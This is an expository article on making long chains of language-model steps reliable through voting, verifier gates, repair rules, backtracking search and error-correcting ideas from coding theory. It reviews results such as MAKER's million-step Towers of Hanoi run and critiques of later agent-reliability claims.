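Their example is a tree of forks in which a hidden coin flip has decided which branch is right at each fork. A call to the generator names the right branch with probability ½ + γ/2 and the wrong one otherwise. A wrong turn leads to more forks that behave exactly like those on the right path, so nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. The system may take as many samples as it likes at each fork and decide when to stop as it goes, but it can't go back. Any such system that reaches the right end with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on average, at least

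(n/4γ²) ln(n/8δ)

calls in total. The reason is that each sample carries only a little information about the coin flip, in proportion to γ², so the chance of choosing wrongly can't fall faster than exponentially with the number of samples. To keep the errors at n forks from adding up to more than about δ, the system has to push each one down to about δ/n, and that takes a number of samples proportional to ln(n/δ).

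With a margin of 0.2, 1,000 forks and a 1% limit on failure, the lower bound is about 59 calls per fork. The voting formula gives 576, so far fewer calls may be enough, but both numbers grow in the same way as the number of forks increases.

With a perfect checker, the system can retry each step until it passes, so the finished chain contains no errors. If an attempt fails with probability ε, each step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average, regardless of the chain's length. A chain of n steps therefore takes an average of n/(1 − ε) calls and as many checks. On the same tree, where an attempt fails 40% of the time, 1,000 forks take about 1,670 calls and 1,670 checks, compared with at least 59,000 calls without feedback.

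The tree is an extreme case, since mistakes in real work often cause visible trouble later. But a silent error, such as the revenue figure in the wrong unit, behaves much like a wrong turn in the tree. On such steps, a system that only samples answers is at a disadvantage, because one reliable check of the source table is as useful as dozens more samples.

### Going back when an error shows

A system can also let some errors through if it later notices them and can return to the point where they began. The theory behind this comes from the study of noisy communication. *Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2017) introduces it with a chess game that Alice and Bob play by telephone, one move each evening. Bob says "B2 to B4", Alice hears "D2 to D4", and many days later Bob announces a victory that makes no sense on Alice's board. The game is a chain because each move depends on the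 moves before it.

Ordinary error-correcting codes protect long messages efficiently, but the sender must know the whole message in advance. A chess player using such a code would have to send a complete strategy covering more than 10^40 positions. *The Adversarial Noise Threshold for Distributed Protocols* (2014) observes that protecting each move separately instead makes either the slowdown or the chance of error large. Voting on each step needs more samples in a longer chain for much the same reason.

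Schulman (1992) showed in *Communication on noisy channels* that a conversation can avoid both problems. Any exchange that takes T rounds over a perfect line can run over a noisy one with a total length only a constant multiple of T. According to *Potent Tree Codes and their applications* (2011), the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the conversation gets longer, whereas the compounding formula predicts that an unprotected chain becomes more likely to fail as it gets longer.

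Gelles describes a simple scheme in this tradition. In every round, each player sends the other their next move, the length of their record of the game, and a hash of that record, which is a short fingerprint that almost always differs when two records differ. If the length and hash a player receives match their own record, the player adds the new move to it. If either doesn't match, the player deletes the last move from their own record, unless the other player's record is longer.

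To see why this works, let g be the number of opening moves on which both records agree with the true game, and let a and b be the lengths of the two records. Define a score

3g − a − b

A round without noise raises the score by at least 1, because either the records match and all three numbers grow by 1, or they differ and at least one player deletes a wrong move. A corrupted round lowers the score by at most 3. Neither record can be shorter than g, so the score is never higher than g, and once it reaches the length of the game, both players have the whole game right. If noise corrupts a fifth of the rounds, then in 5,000 rounds the score gains at least 4,000 and loses at most 3,000. The net gain of at least 1,000 is enough to complete a game of 1,000 moves. A game of 10,000 moves takes 50,000 rounds, so the slowdown is still a factor of five. This holds wherever the corrupted rounds fall,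 even if an adversary chooses them.

Schulman's own method, in *Coding for interactive communication* (1996), uses *tree codes* instead of deletions. Each transmission depends on everything sent before it, so later transmissions help the receiver correct errors in earlier ones.

A check can come late without ruining an agent's task, as long as the system makes more progress in good rounds than it loses in bad ones. But the chess players have two advantages over an agent. The first is that they can delete a move from a notebook, whereas an agent can't always take back a payment or an email. The second matters more: the noise is all on the telephone line. Each player knows exactly which moves they meant to make, so if the two records match, they are right. Two copies of a language model may produce matching records because they made the same mistake.

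### Agent networks as error-correcting codes

Most checks on an agent's work cover only a few steps each. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) study what many small, overlapping checks can establish together. They borrow from low-density parity-check codes, which link a message's bits through many small constraints so that a receiver can work out missing bits from the ones that arrived. In their model, each bit is a claim such as "step 3 is valid", and each constraint is a check on a small group of steps.

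Information can go missing when an agent abstains from judging a step, a check times out, or a message between agents gets lost, but none of the parts ever certifies something false.

The worked example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers, n = 2k and m = 2j, is even. Step 3 mistakenly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). A separate agent examines each step on its own. The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm them, while the other two abstain. Three further checks test groups of steps together. The check on steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be valid. The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, so the flaw must be in step 3. The check on steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but the other results already determine which steps are valid.

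A pass is more informative than a failure in this scheme because it clears every step in the group, while a failure identifies the invalid step only if all the others are already known to be valid. If the agent for step 2 had abstained too, the failed check could not have shown which of steps 2 and 3 was invalid, and further rounds would not have helped. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik show how to predict the fraction of claims that a large network leaves unresolved, and how to break up small clusters of unresolved claims by adding cross-checks. They also prove that abstentions, timeouts and lost messages can't be combined into a single noise level, so a developer has to work out separately how much reducing each one would help.

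### Assumptions that language models may break

The voting results require independent samples. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another, but he assumed independence for simplicity. In his restoring organ, the output of each majority gate splits into three lines that are always right or wrong together, so he had to shuffle the lines before the next vote to keep each gate's inputs independent. Samples that all overlook the words "in thousands" are also wrong together, but shuffling cannot make them independent. How often models share mistakes, and what remains of the guarantees when they do, are large separate questions.

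Voting also needs the right answer to be the most common one at *every* step, which a high average accuracy doesn't ensure. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves a counterpart to the voting bound: with two possible answers, a majority vote converges on the wrong one if samples are right less than half the time. For example, samples in a chain of 1,000 steps might be right 99.9% of the time at every step but one, where they are right 40% of the time. The average is still above 99.8%. Without voting, the chain succeeds about 15% of the time. With 576 votes per step, it succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts, because the vote at the weak step almost always picks the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found such variation when they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work through chains of modular arithmetic. The share of wrong samples differed sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single pooled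 error rate did not describe the data.

Voting also requires deciding when two answers are the same. Von Neumann's lines carry one of two values, and even the extensions to larger alphabets assume a fixed list of symbols. In free text, the right answer might come up in 60% of samples but in four different wordings of 15% each, and lose the vote to a wrong answer that always appears in the same words and takes 40%. Another model could group the answers by meaning before the count, but that model can fail, like von Neumann's gates, and he observed that no machine is more reliable than its last component. If grouping errors make the wrong answer win once in 1,000 steps, extra samples can't bring the error rate per step below 1 in 1,000.

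Finally, whatever restores the chain has to be sound. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik say that their theory does not cover confident wrong messages, such as tests that all pass although the code is wrong. A small change to their four-step proof shows the damage one such message can do. Suppose the agent for step 3 confidently approves the faulty step instead of abstaining, and the agent for step 2 abstains. The check on steps 1, 2 and 3 still fails. But steps 1 and 3 now count as valid, so the logic that previously found the flaw identifies step 2 as faulty, although it is correct. A repair based on that result would rewrite step 2 and leave the error in step 3.

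## How accurate must a step checker be to help?

How much an imperfect checker helps depends on its false-accept rate α, its true-accept rate β, and how often the generator is right.

### One gate

As an example, suppose a chain has 1,000 steps, every error is fatal, and the generator errs on 1% of steps. The checker has an α of 10% and a β of 95%. When it rejects a step, the generator retries that step from scratch until an attempt passes.

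Out of 100,000 attempts, 99,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong. The checker accepts 94,050 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones. The error rate among accepted steps is therefore 100 in 94,150, or about 0.106%.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a step is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right. A right attempt passes with probability β and a wrong one with probability α, so

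odds after acceptance = pβ / ((1 − p)α) = odds before × β/α

Aksu calls this the verification odds law. In the example, β/α is 9.5, so one gate raises the odds from 99:1 to about 940:1. The chain succeeds about 35% of the time, compared with 0.004% without checking.

Retries add only about 6% to the number of attempts. An attempt passes with probability pβ + (1 − p)α, here 94.15%, so each step takes about 1.06 attempts on average, and the whole chain needs about 62 retries. About 53 of them replace correct steps. A checker can therefore be wrong in about 85% of its rejections and still make the chain 8,000 times as likely to succeed.

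Under this scheme, reducing α usually helps more than raising β. Raising β to 100% would lift the chain's success only from 35% to 36%, while halving α to 5% would lift it to 59%. A much stricter checker, which rejects half of all right steps but accepts only 1% of wrong ones, would lift it to 82% but would need about 1,020 retries. For the same reason, *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) recommends that software treat a crashed or timed-out check as a rejection. Treating it as a pass would raise α whenever the system was under load.

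### Several gates

If a step must pass two checkers, their errors are independent when one checker's verdict gives no information about the other's once we know whether the step is right. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the step is right by that checker's β/α, so checkers with the same β/α add the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. In the example, each checker adds 0.98 to the base-10 logarithm, which is almost one more nine of reliability.

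| Independent gates | Odds that an accepted step is right | Log-odds (base 10) | Success over 1,000 steps | Expected retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 | 940 to 1 | 2.97 | 35% | 62 |
| 2 | 8,935 to 1 | 3.95 | 89% | 119 |
| 3 | 84,880 to 1 | 4.93 | 98.8% | 178 |

Longer chains need more gates, but not many more. To keep the chance of failure over n steps below δ, it is enough to push the error rate of each step below δ/n, by the same union bound that applied to voting. The number of gates this takes is roughly

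k = (log(n/δ) − log(odds before)) / log(β/α)

To keep the chance of failure to 1%, the example needs four gates per step for 1,000 steps and seven for a million. Aksu proves a version of this result for tasks that split repeatedly into subtasks. Adding gates also adds false alarms. A correct step passes all seven gates only 70% of the time, but that still means fewer than 1.5 attempts per step on average.

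Gates have their biggest advantage over voting when the generator is barely better than chance. Aksu considers a generator that is right 55% of the time, with checkers that accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five gates bring the error rate below one in 1,000 with a few dozen calls, including regenerated attempts. Voting would need about 950 samples to reach the same error rate, or 1,400 by the cruder bound Aksu uses.

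This analysis assumes that the gates err independently. Two checkers that read the same evidence in the same way may be little better than one, so the 89% for two gates is a best case. The *Maestro Order* simulation in which two gates raise reliability from 55% to 98% doesn't test this assumption, because its verdicts come from a model with assumed error rates. Aksu therefore advises developers to measure α and β wherever the truth later becomes known, and to assume a checker is no more accurate than those measurements show.

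### Steps that the generator usually gets wrong

A gate multiplies the existing odds that a step is right, so it helps much less when those odds are very poor. Suppose only 1% of attempts at a hard step are right. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right. A second independent gate raises this to 48% and a third to 90%.

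One such step among 1,000 ordinary ones raises the average error rate only from 1% to 1.1%, but it cuts the chain's chance of success from 35% to 3% with one gate, and from 89% to 43% with two. As with voting, a good average can hide a step that largely determines whether the chain succeeds.

Allowing more retries doesn't help, because the system stops at the first answer that passes. That takes about nine attempts on average, while getting the first right answer takes about a hundred. An accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if β/α, the ratio of the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 here. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers (β) could therefore accept no more than about 1% of wrong ones (α).

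Several rejections in a row are a warning sign, however. If the system gives up after four failed attempts, it stops at the hard step 63% of the time. A chain of 1,000 ordinary steps would reach that limit only about 1% of the time, if false alarms are independent across retries. But a checker that misunderstands a particular step might reject every correct attempt at it, and the system would then stop unnecessarily.

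*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of outputting a wrong chain by letting the system answer "I don't know" instead of completing one. The generator needs only some minimum chance of producing a right next step. If that chance is 50%, it would complete 20 steps unaided about once in a million attempts. With the checker, the system tries each step repeatedly, up to a limit that grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, and answers "I don't know" if nothing passes. The bound on wrong chains depends only on the checker's false accepts. False alarms make the system give up more often.

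An α of zero would therefore rule out wrong chains altogether, but Balcan and colleagues also show that a learner may make many mistakes before it learns such a checker. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for judging steps, one of them perfect, and the learner finds out after each judgement whether it was right. A learner that may err in both directions can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case, each wrong rejection eliminates just one candidate, and the learner makes 1,023 mistakes. For the class of rules that produces this worst case, allowing a single false accept reduces the total to one mistake.

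The proof assumes that the candidate rules include a perfect one. This is plausible for checking arithmetic, but less so for judging whether a summary of a contract is fair.

### Repairing a step instead of replacing it

Many agents revise a rejected step instead of redoing it from scratch. A false alarm then wastes time and can also lead the agent to make a correct step wrong.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes such a system with four rates. The catch rate c, or 1 − α, is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags, and the fix rate r is the share of those that the repair puts right. (The r in the earlier repair model covered noticing and fixing together.) The false-alarm rate f is 1 − β, and the breakage rate b is the share of wrongly flagged steps that the repair spoils. A step that was right with probability p is now right with probability

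p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Right steps that survive contribute p(1 − fb), and errors that the system catches and fixes contribute (1 − p)cr. Checking helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

This example uses the same generator and checker as before, with p at 99%, c at 90% and f at 5%, and assumes that repairs fix 75% of the errors they receive. If repairs never spoil a correct step, the 1,000-step chain succeeds about 4% of the time, compared with 35% for regeneration. If they spoil 8% of the correct steps they receive, the success rate falls to 0.07%. If they spoil more than about 14%, the chain succeeds less often than it would with no checker.

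This condition is harder to meet when the generator is better, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right steps to spoil. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule in terms of the share of wrong answers that an operation corrects (the correction rate) and the share of right answers that it corrupts (the corruption rate). The correction rate must be more than p/(1 − p) times the corruption rate. Liu and Meng reached the same rule independently that year.

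| Accuracy before the repair | Correction rate must exceed corruption rate by a factor of | Corruption rate that no repair can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | above 33% |
| 95% | 19 | above 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | above 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 | above 0.1% |

Reitich applies this to a result that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly, reviewed its own answers without outside help, and ended with 183 correct. Only 9 answers were wrong at the start, so the review fixed at most 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The researchers also had the model revise only the answers they knew to be wrong. With no false alarms, it could not spoil any correct answers, and its score rose to 195.

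GPT-4 is an old model, but the arithmetic applies to any accurate generator. Reitich had Llama 3.2, a small open model, solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing a worked solution to each from Mistral, another small open model. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Even fixing all 81 would not have made up for the 114 it lost. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 wrong answers and abandoned 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Mistral had more wrong answers to fix, and its help came from the stronger model.

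No checker decided which answers to revise in that experiment, so every right answer was at risk. Adding a checker can make even an error-prone reviser useful. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, or 7.8%. If it revised every step, it could help only a generator less than 93% accurate, even if it fixed every error. If it revised only the steps flagged by the example's checker, which flags 5% of right steps, it would spoil only 0.4% of all right steps. It would then help a 99% accurate generator if it fixed at least 43% of the errors the checker caught.

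Dastidar, who works for the company that sells the agent, measured the rates on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The checker flagged eight results, all of them wrong, and missed another 32 errors. The system repaired six of the eight. The catch rate was therefore 20% and the fix rate 75%, with no observed false alarms. Checking corrected the results of 1.5% of tasks, as the formula predicts.

A checker that raises no false alarms on 357 correct results could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. This system gets roughly 90% of tasks right, so even a 1% rate could not have cancelled the gain from checking. For a generator that gets 99% of steps right, the same rate would cancel the gain if repairs spoiled more than about 15% of the correct steps they received. A more accurate generator therefore needs a larger test of its checker before anyone can be confident that the checker does no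 harm.

Measured rates also don't necessarily carry over to other work. Reitich used rates from a mixture of easy and hard arithmetic problems to predict accuracy at each difficulty level, and the predictions were off by 7.1 percentage points on average. Using separate rates for each level almost halved that error. In another test, a model chose among four candidate answers, with the original answer listed first. When the same four answers were shuffled, the estimated share of right answers that the model gave up rose from 1.7% to 8.4%.

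### Scores, forward search and backtracking

Many learned checkers give each step a score instead of a verdict. Researchers call a model trained to do this a *process reward model*. One natural score for a partial answer is the chance that the generator will reach an acceptable result if it continues from there.

If the scores were exact, a system could build its answer one step at a time without reaching a dead end or going back. It would choose each step with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the score of the answer with that step added. It would then produce acceptable answers in the same proportions as if someone had run the generator many times and kept only the acceptable outputs.

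Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show how small scoring errors spoil this. In their example, a generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. If the checker overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, a system that only moves forward picks a over b 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 1,000 letters, the average string contains 524 a's, while a fair process would average 500, typically varying by about 16. Every string is still acceptable, but the mix of strings is distorted. The distortion grows with the square root of the length, until the output hardly resembles the intended mix.

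In their other example, the score is delayed. The score after each step reflects only the steps before it, so it can't guide the choice of the current step, but it does give information about the previous one. A system can use that information only if it can go back, because it has already taken the step by the time the score drops.

The VGB algorithm treats the possible partial answers as a tree and takes a random walk through it. At each move, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it either deletes the last step or adds a new one. The weight of deletion is the score of the current partial answer. The weight of each possible addition is the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the score of the longer answer. If a partial answer scored well but all of its continuations score badly, the algorithm is more likely to delete a step than add one.

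The main guarantee has two conditions. Every score must be within a factor of 1 + e of its true value, where e measures the scoring error, and the system must have an exact check of finished answers. For an answer of H steps, about

H² × (1 + e)⁴

moves are then enough, apart from logarithmic factors. If the walk is at a finished answer when it stops, that answer comes from the right distribution, to whatever accuracy the user chooses. Scoring errors along the way make the search slower but don't bias the result.

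This is because the weights make the walk cross each link of the tree equally often in both directions in the long run. Inflating a partial answer's score therefore adds as many departures from it as visits to it. A finished answer has only one link, back to its last partial answer, so how often the walk visits it depends only on the generator's probability of producing it and on the final check, which is exact.

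The square of H appears because the walk goes back so often. With perfect scores, the walk is as likely to delete a step as to add one along the way, so, like a walk decided by coin flips, it needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. It also spends only about 1/H of its time at finished answers, so the simplest version needs about H³ moves. A modified version needs about H², which for 1,000 steps is on the order of a million moves, compared with 1,000 for a system that never turns back. Sampling whole answers and checking only the end can be far worse, since a random string of 100 letters avoids c only about once in 400 quadrillion tries.

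A checker can be wrong by a factor of two everywhere and still meet the condition on scores, but not if it misses a dead end. The true score of a hopeless partial answer is zero, so any positive score for it is wrong by an infinite factor. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires scores to be accurate only on average over good answers, and needs no exact final check. It limits how much rarer most good answers can be than they should be, but the limit can be loose. For 1,000 steps, scores off by an average factor of two, and a 10% allowance for exceptions, a good answer could be almost two million times rarer than it should be. The number of moves in that result grows with the fifth power of the length.

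Their experiments with language models are small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. Backtracking brought test-case lengths closer to the intended mix than forward-only sampling did, but made no clear difference to the types of object the test cases contained. In another, the model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e, and the version with backtracking produced more coherent sentences. Most of these gains required extra computation. To save time, the researchers also stopped each walk at the first finished answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut.

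## Has error correction carried a model through a very long task?

Error correction has carried a model through a very long task at least once, producing a puzzle solution of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the system that produced the solution with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For every move, MAKER had the model answer repeatedly and chose among the answers by vote. No separate checker judged the moves, so the result is evidence about voting but provides little evidence about gates.

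The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. It starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Language models had done badly when they wrote out all the moves in one answer. According to Meyerson and colleagues, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost never with more. Planning doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that even when models were given an explicit algorithm for a version of the puzzle, their failures fitted a curve for small random errors that accumulate.

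### How MAKER works

MAKER makes a fresh set of model calls for each move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a short strategy. Under this strategy, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't move it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which both go into the calls for the following move.

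No call includes the game's earlier history. The model doesn't need it for this puzzle, because the position, the previous move and the strategy fully determine the next move. Leaving it out also prevents the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, because no record of past mistakes builds up. In trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

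For each move, the system collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the resulting position both match exactly.

The system doesn't count answers that run past 750 tokens or break the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves where there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The format test also rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, which is a small outside check on the step, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal.

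### Why a lead of three is enough

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for the vote. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, because the remaining votes cancel out. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so this factor is also the odds that the right answer wins. Turning the odds into a probability gives

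P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A chain of n steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power n. For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, that gives:

| Lead required (k) | 1 answer in 1,000 wrong | 1 in 100 wrong | 1 in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 35% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% | about 0% |
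| 8 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97.6% |

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success. A lead of three achieves this if fewer than about 1 answer in 275 is wrong, while a lead of two requires fewer than 1 in 4,500. In their tests, gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000.

If each vote is right with probability p, the correct answer's lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. At one error in 1,000 votes, a lead of three takes barely more than three votes per step, or about 3.15 million for the whole puzzle. Stopping at a set lead takes fewer votes than collecting a fixed number. When votes are right 99% of the time, a lead of four takes 4.1 votes per step on average and has about a 1% chance of failing somewhere in a million steps, while a fixed vote needs 11 per step for similar reliability.

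Each one-vote increase in the required lead, k, divides the failure rate per step by a constant factor, so k must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, n. The total compute for all n steps is therefore proportional to n ln n.

The cost of a task grows exponentially with m if each call has to supply m moves in a row. Two answers match only if they agree on every move. Meyerson and colleagues model the vote as a contest between the fully correct block and one rival with a single error. If p is the chance of getting one move right, only a fraction p^(m − 1) of answers match either block, and the rest are wasted. This raises the cost of the whole task by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1). At an error rate of 1 in 100 moves, the task costs 2.7 times as much with blocks of 100 moves as with single moves, and about 23,000 times as much with blocks of 1,000.

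This argument for single moves is weaker for a more accurate model. At one error in 1,000 moves, using blocks of 100 moves would add only about 10% to the cost. But the formula assumes that the model's error rate stays constant throughout a long answer, and the running-sum experiments suggest that it often rises.

The same arithmetic favours cheap models. Among the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues tried, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if it never erred and needed no votes.

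### Were the errors independent?

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence that errors don't recur. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one-in-four chance of recurring, there would be about a 6% chance that none did.

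The full run was a far larger test, and it did show errors shared between votes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the researchers allowed long answers and used a lenient parser that repaired bad formatting. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced that number but hardly changed the average error rate, so the discard rule helped mainly by removing errors that would have recurred from one vote to the next.

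Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the model read one of the lists backwards. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at the top of the peg and others at the bottom. Votes had to match on both the move and the resulting position, so the wrong votes were split between two versions, which can only have helped the right answer.

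Requiring a lead of three votes gives little protection at such a step. If 60% of answers were right and the wrong ones all agreed, the wrong answer would win 23% of the time, however accurate the model was on other steps. Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples for step 10,241, and the right answer's lead kept growing. They report only one full run, so any estimate of MAKER's chance of succeeding again has to come from the formula.

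### A puzzle with a known solution

A few lines of ordinary code solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, and the strategy in MAKER's prompt is close to being such a program in English. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, argues that it matters more whether systems built with language models can play the game, and that they have been able to for several generations of models. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code would solve the puzzle, but reply that they wanted to test how far a system of model calls can scale. This seems fair, since few other tasks have a million steps with known answers.

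They also answer the objection that real tasks usually tolerate a few mistakes. They say that some safety-critical systems tolerate none, and that a test that forbids every error forces researchers to deal with rare kinds of error they might otherwise overlook.

A more serious limitation is how much people supplied in advance. They provided the strategy, defined the steps and chose a puzzle in which each step has one right answer in a fixed notation. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work.

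In an appendix, Meyerson and colleagues describe a test in which a more general version of MAKER had to plan its own steps for multiplying pairs of five-digit or six-digit numbers. Some model calls proposed a way to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. The system split each part again, to a fixed depth of five, and other calls solved the smallest pieces. Workable plans rarely match word for word, so further calls to gpt-4.1-mini compared the candidates and voted for the best. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones.

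These judging calls are closer to checkers than anything in the main experiment, and they run on the same model as the generator. The trial is also much smaller than the main experiment, since five levels of splitting produce at most a few dozen pieces. Multiplication also has a standard method that appears many times in any model's training data.

### A much shorter puzzle that defeats voting

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used MAKER's single-move calls and voting rule, again with a lead of three but without the discard rule, on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap sides by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained a winning strategy. The table gives the share of runs that solved the puzzle.

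| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
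| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The outcome depends on whether the puzzle contains a move that the model usually gets wrong, not on the puzzle's length. GPT-5.2 with voting nearly always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one. Its error rate was near zero on most moves but exceeded 50% on a few. On those moves, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and extra votes only confirmed it. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also reports that models commonly concentrate on a single wrong answer.

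In the typical mistake, the model chose the right move but dropped or added a checker when it copied out a long row of identical letters. Hanoi disks have numbers, which probably makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé banned outside tools, but a program that counted the checkers would catch these errors, much as MAKER's format test catches a missing disk. Rejecting answers that fail the count and retrying could get the system past even a move that the model usually gets wrong, as long as the check catches most of the wrong answers.

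Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model more context. If the first answers to a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system then votes on what these longer answers imply for the current move. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. MAKER's principle of giving each call as little context as possible can therefore make some steps harder.

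With o4-mini, LEAD used about four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. It also never looks ahead if the first answers all agree on a wrong move. For GPT-5.2's largest puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the initial votes to 70 per move to make such false agreement rare.

### Attempts on office work

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues still cited MAKER as the example of voting that sustains a million steps. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the run, or one of similar length on ordinary work. The May 2026 research update from Cognizant's lab, *Latest AI Research & Innovations*, lists no successor.

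*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for everyday tasks. It reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma, and a 14,700-fold improvement over a single small model. The system handles invoices, support tickets and contracts. It splits a job into small actions and runs each one five times, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It then groups answers with similar meanings and chooses from the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds samples, up to 13 in total. Pushkin and Abbé's results give some support to mixing models, since different models made errors on largely different moves.

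These error rates are projections. According to the paper's appendix, they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", starting from a 5% error rate per answer and assuming that errors are independent. For 13 answers, the formula gives about one error per million, and the claimed 3.4 per million is the industry target. At the claimed rate, a tester would have to grade nearly 300,000 actions to expect one error, but the jobs in the paper contain only six to eight actions each.

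The paper's other figures also undercut the projection. It reports a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Under its formula, this means an 8% chance that the models are all right or all wrong together, in which case they are wrong 5% of the time. Multiplying the two gives an error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. The paper nevertheless says that a vote of 11 could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solved correctly, its equation allows no correlation with 11 answers and only about 0.00005 with 13. Patel and colleagues do report that, in use, about 11% of actions needed extra votes and the system found an overcharge of $234.18 on one invoice. Neither observation measures how often the final answers were wrong.

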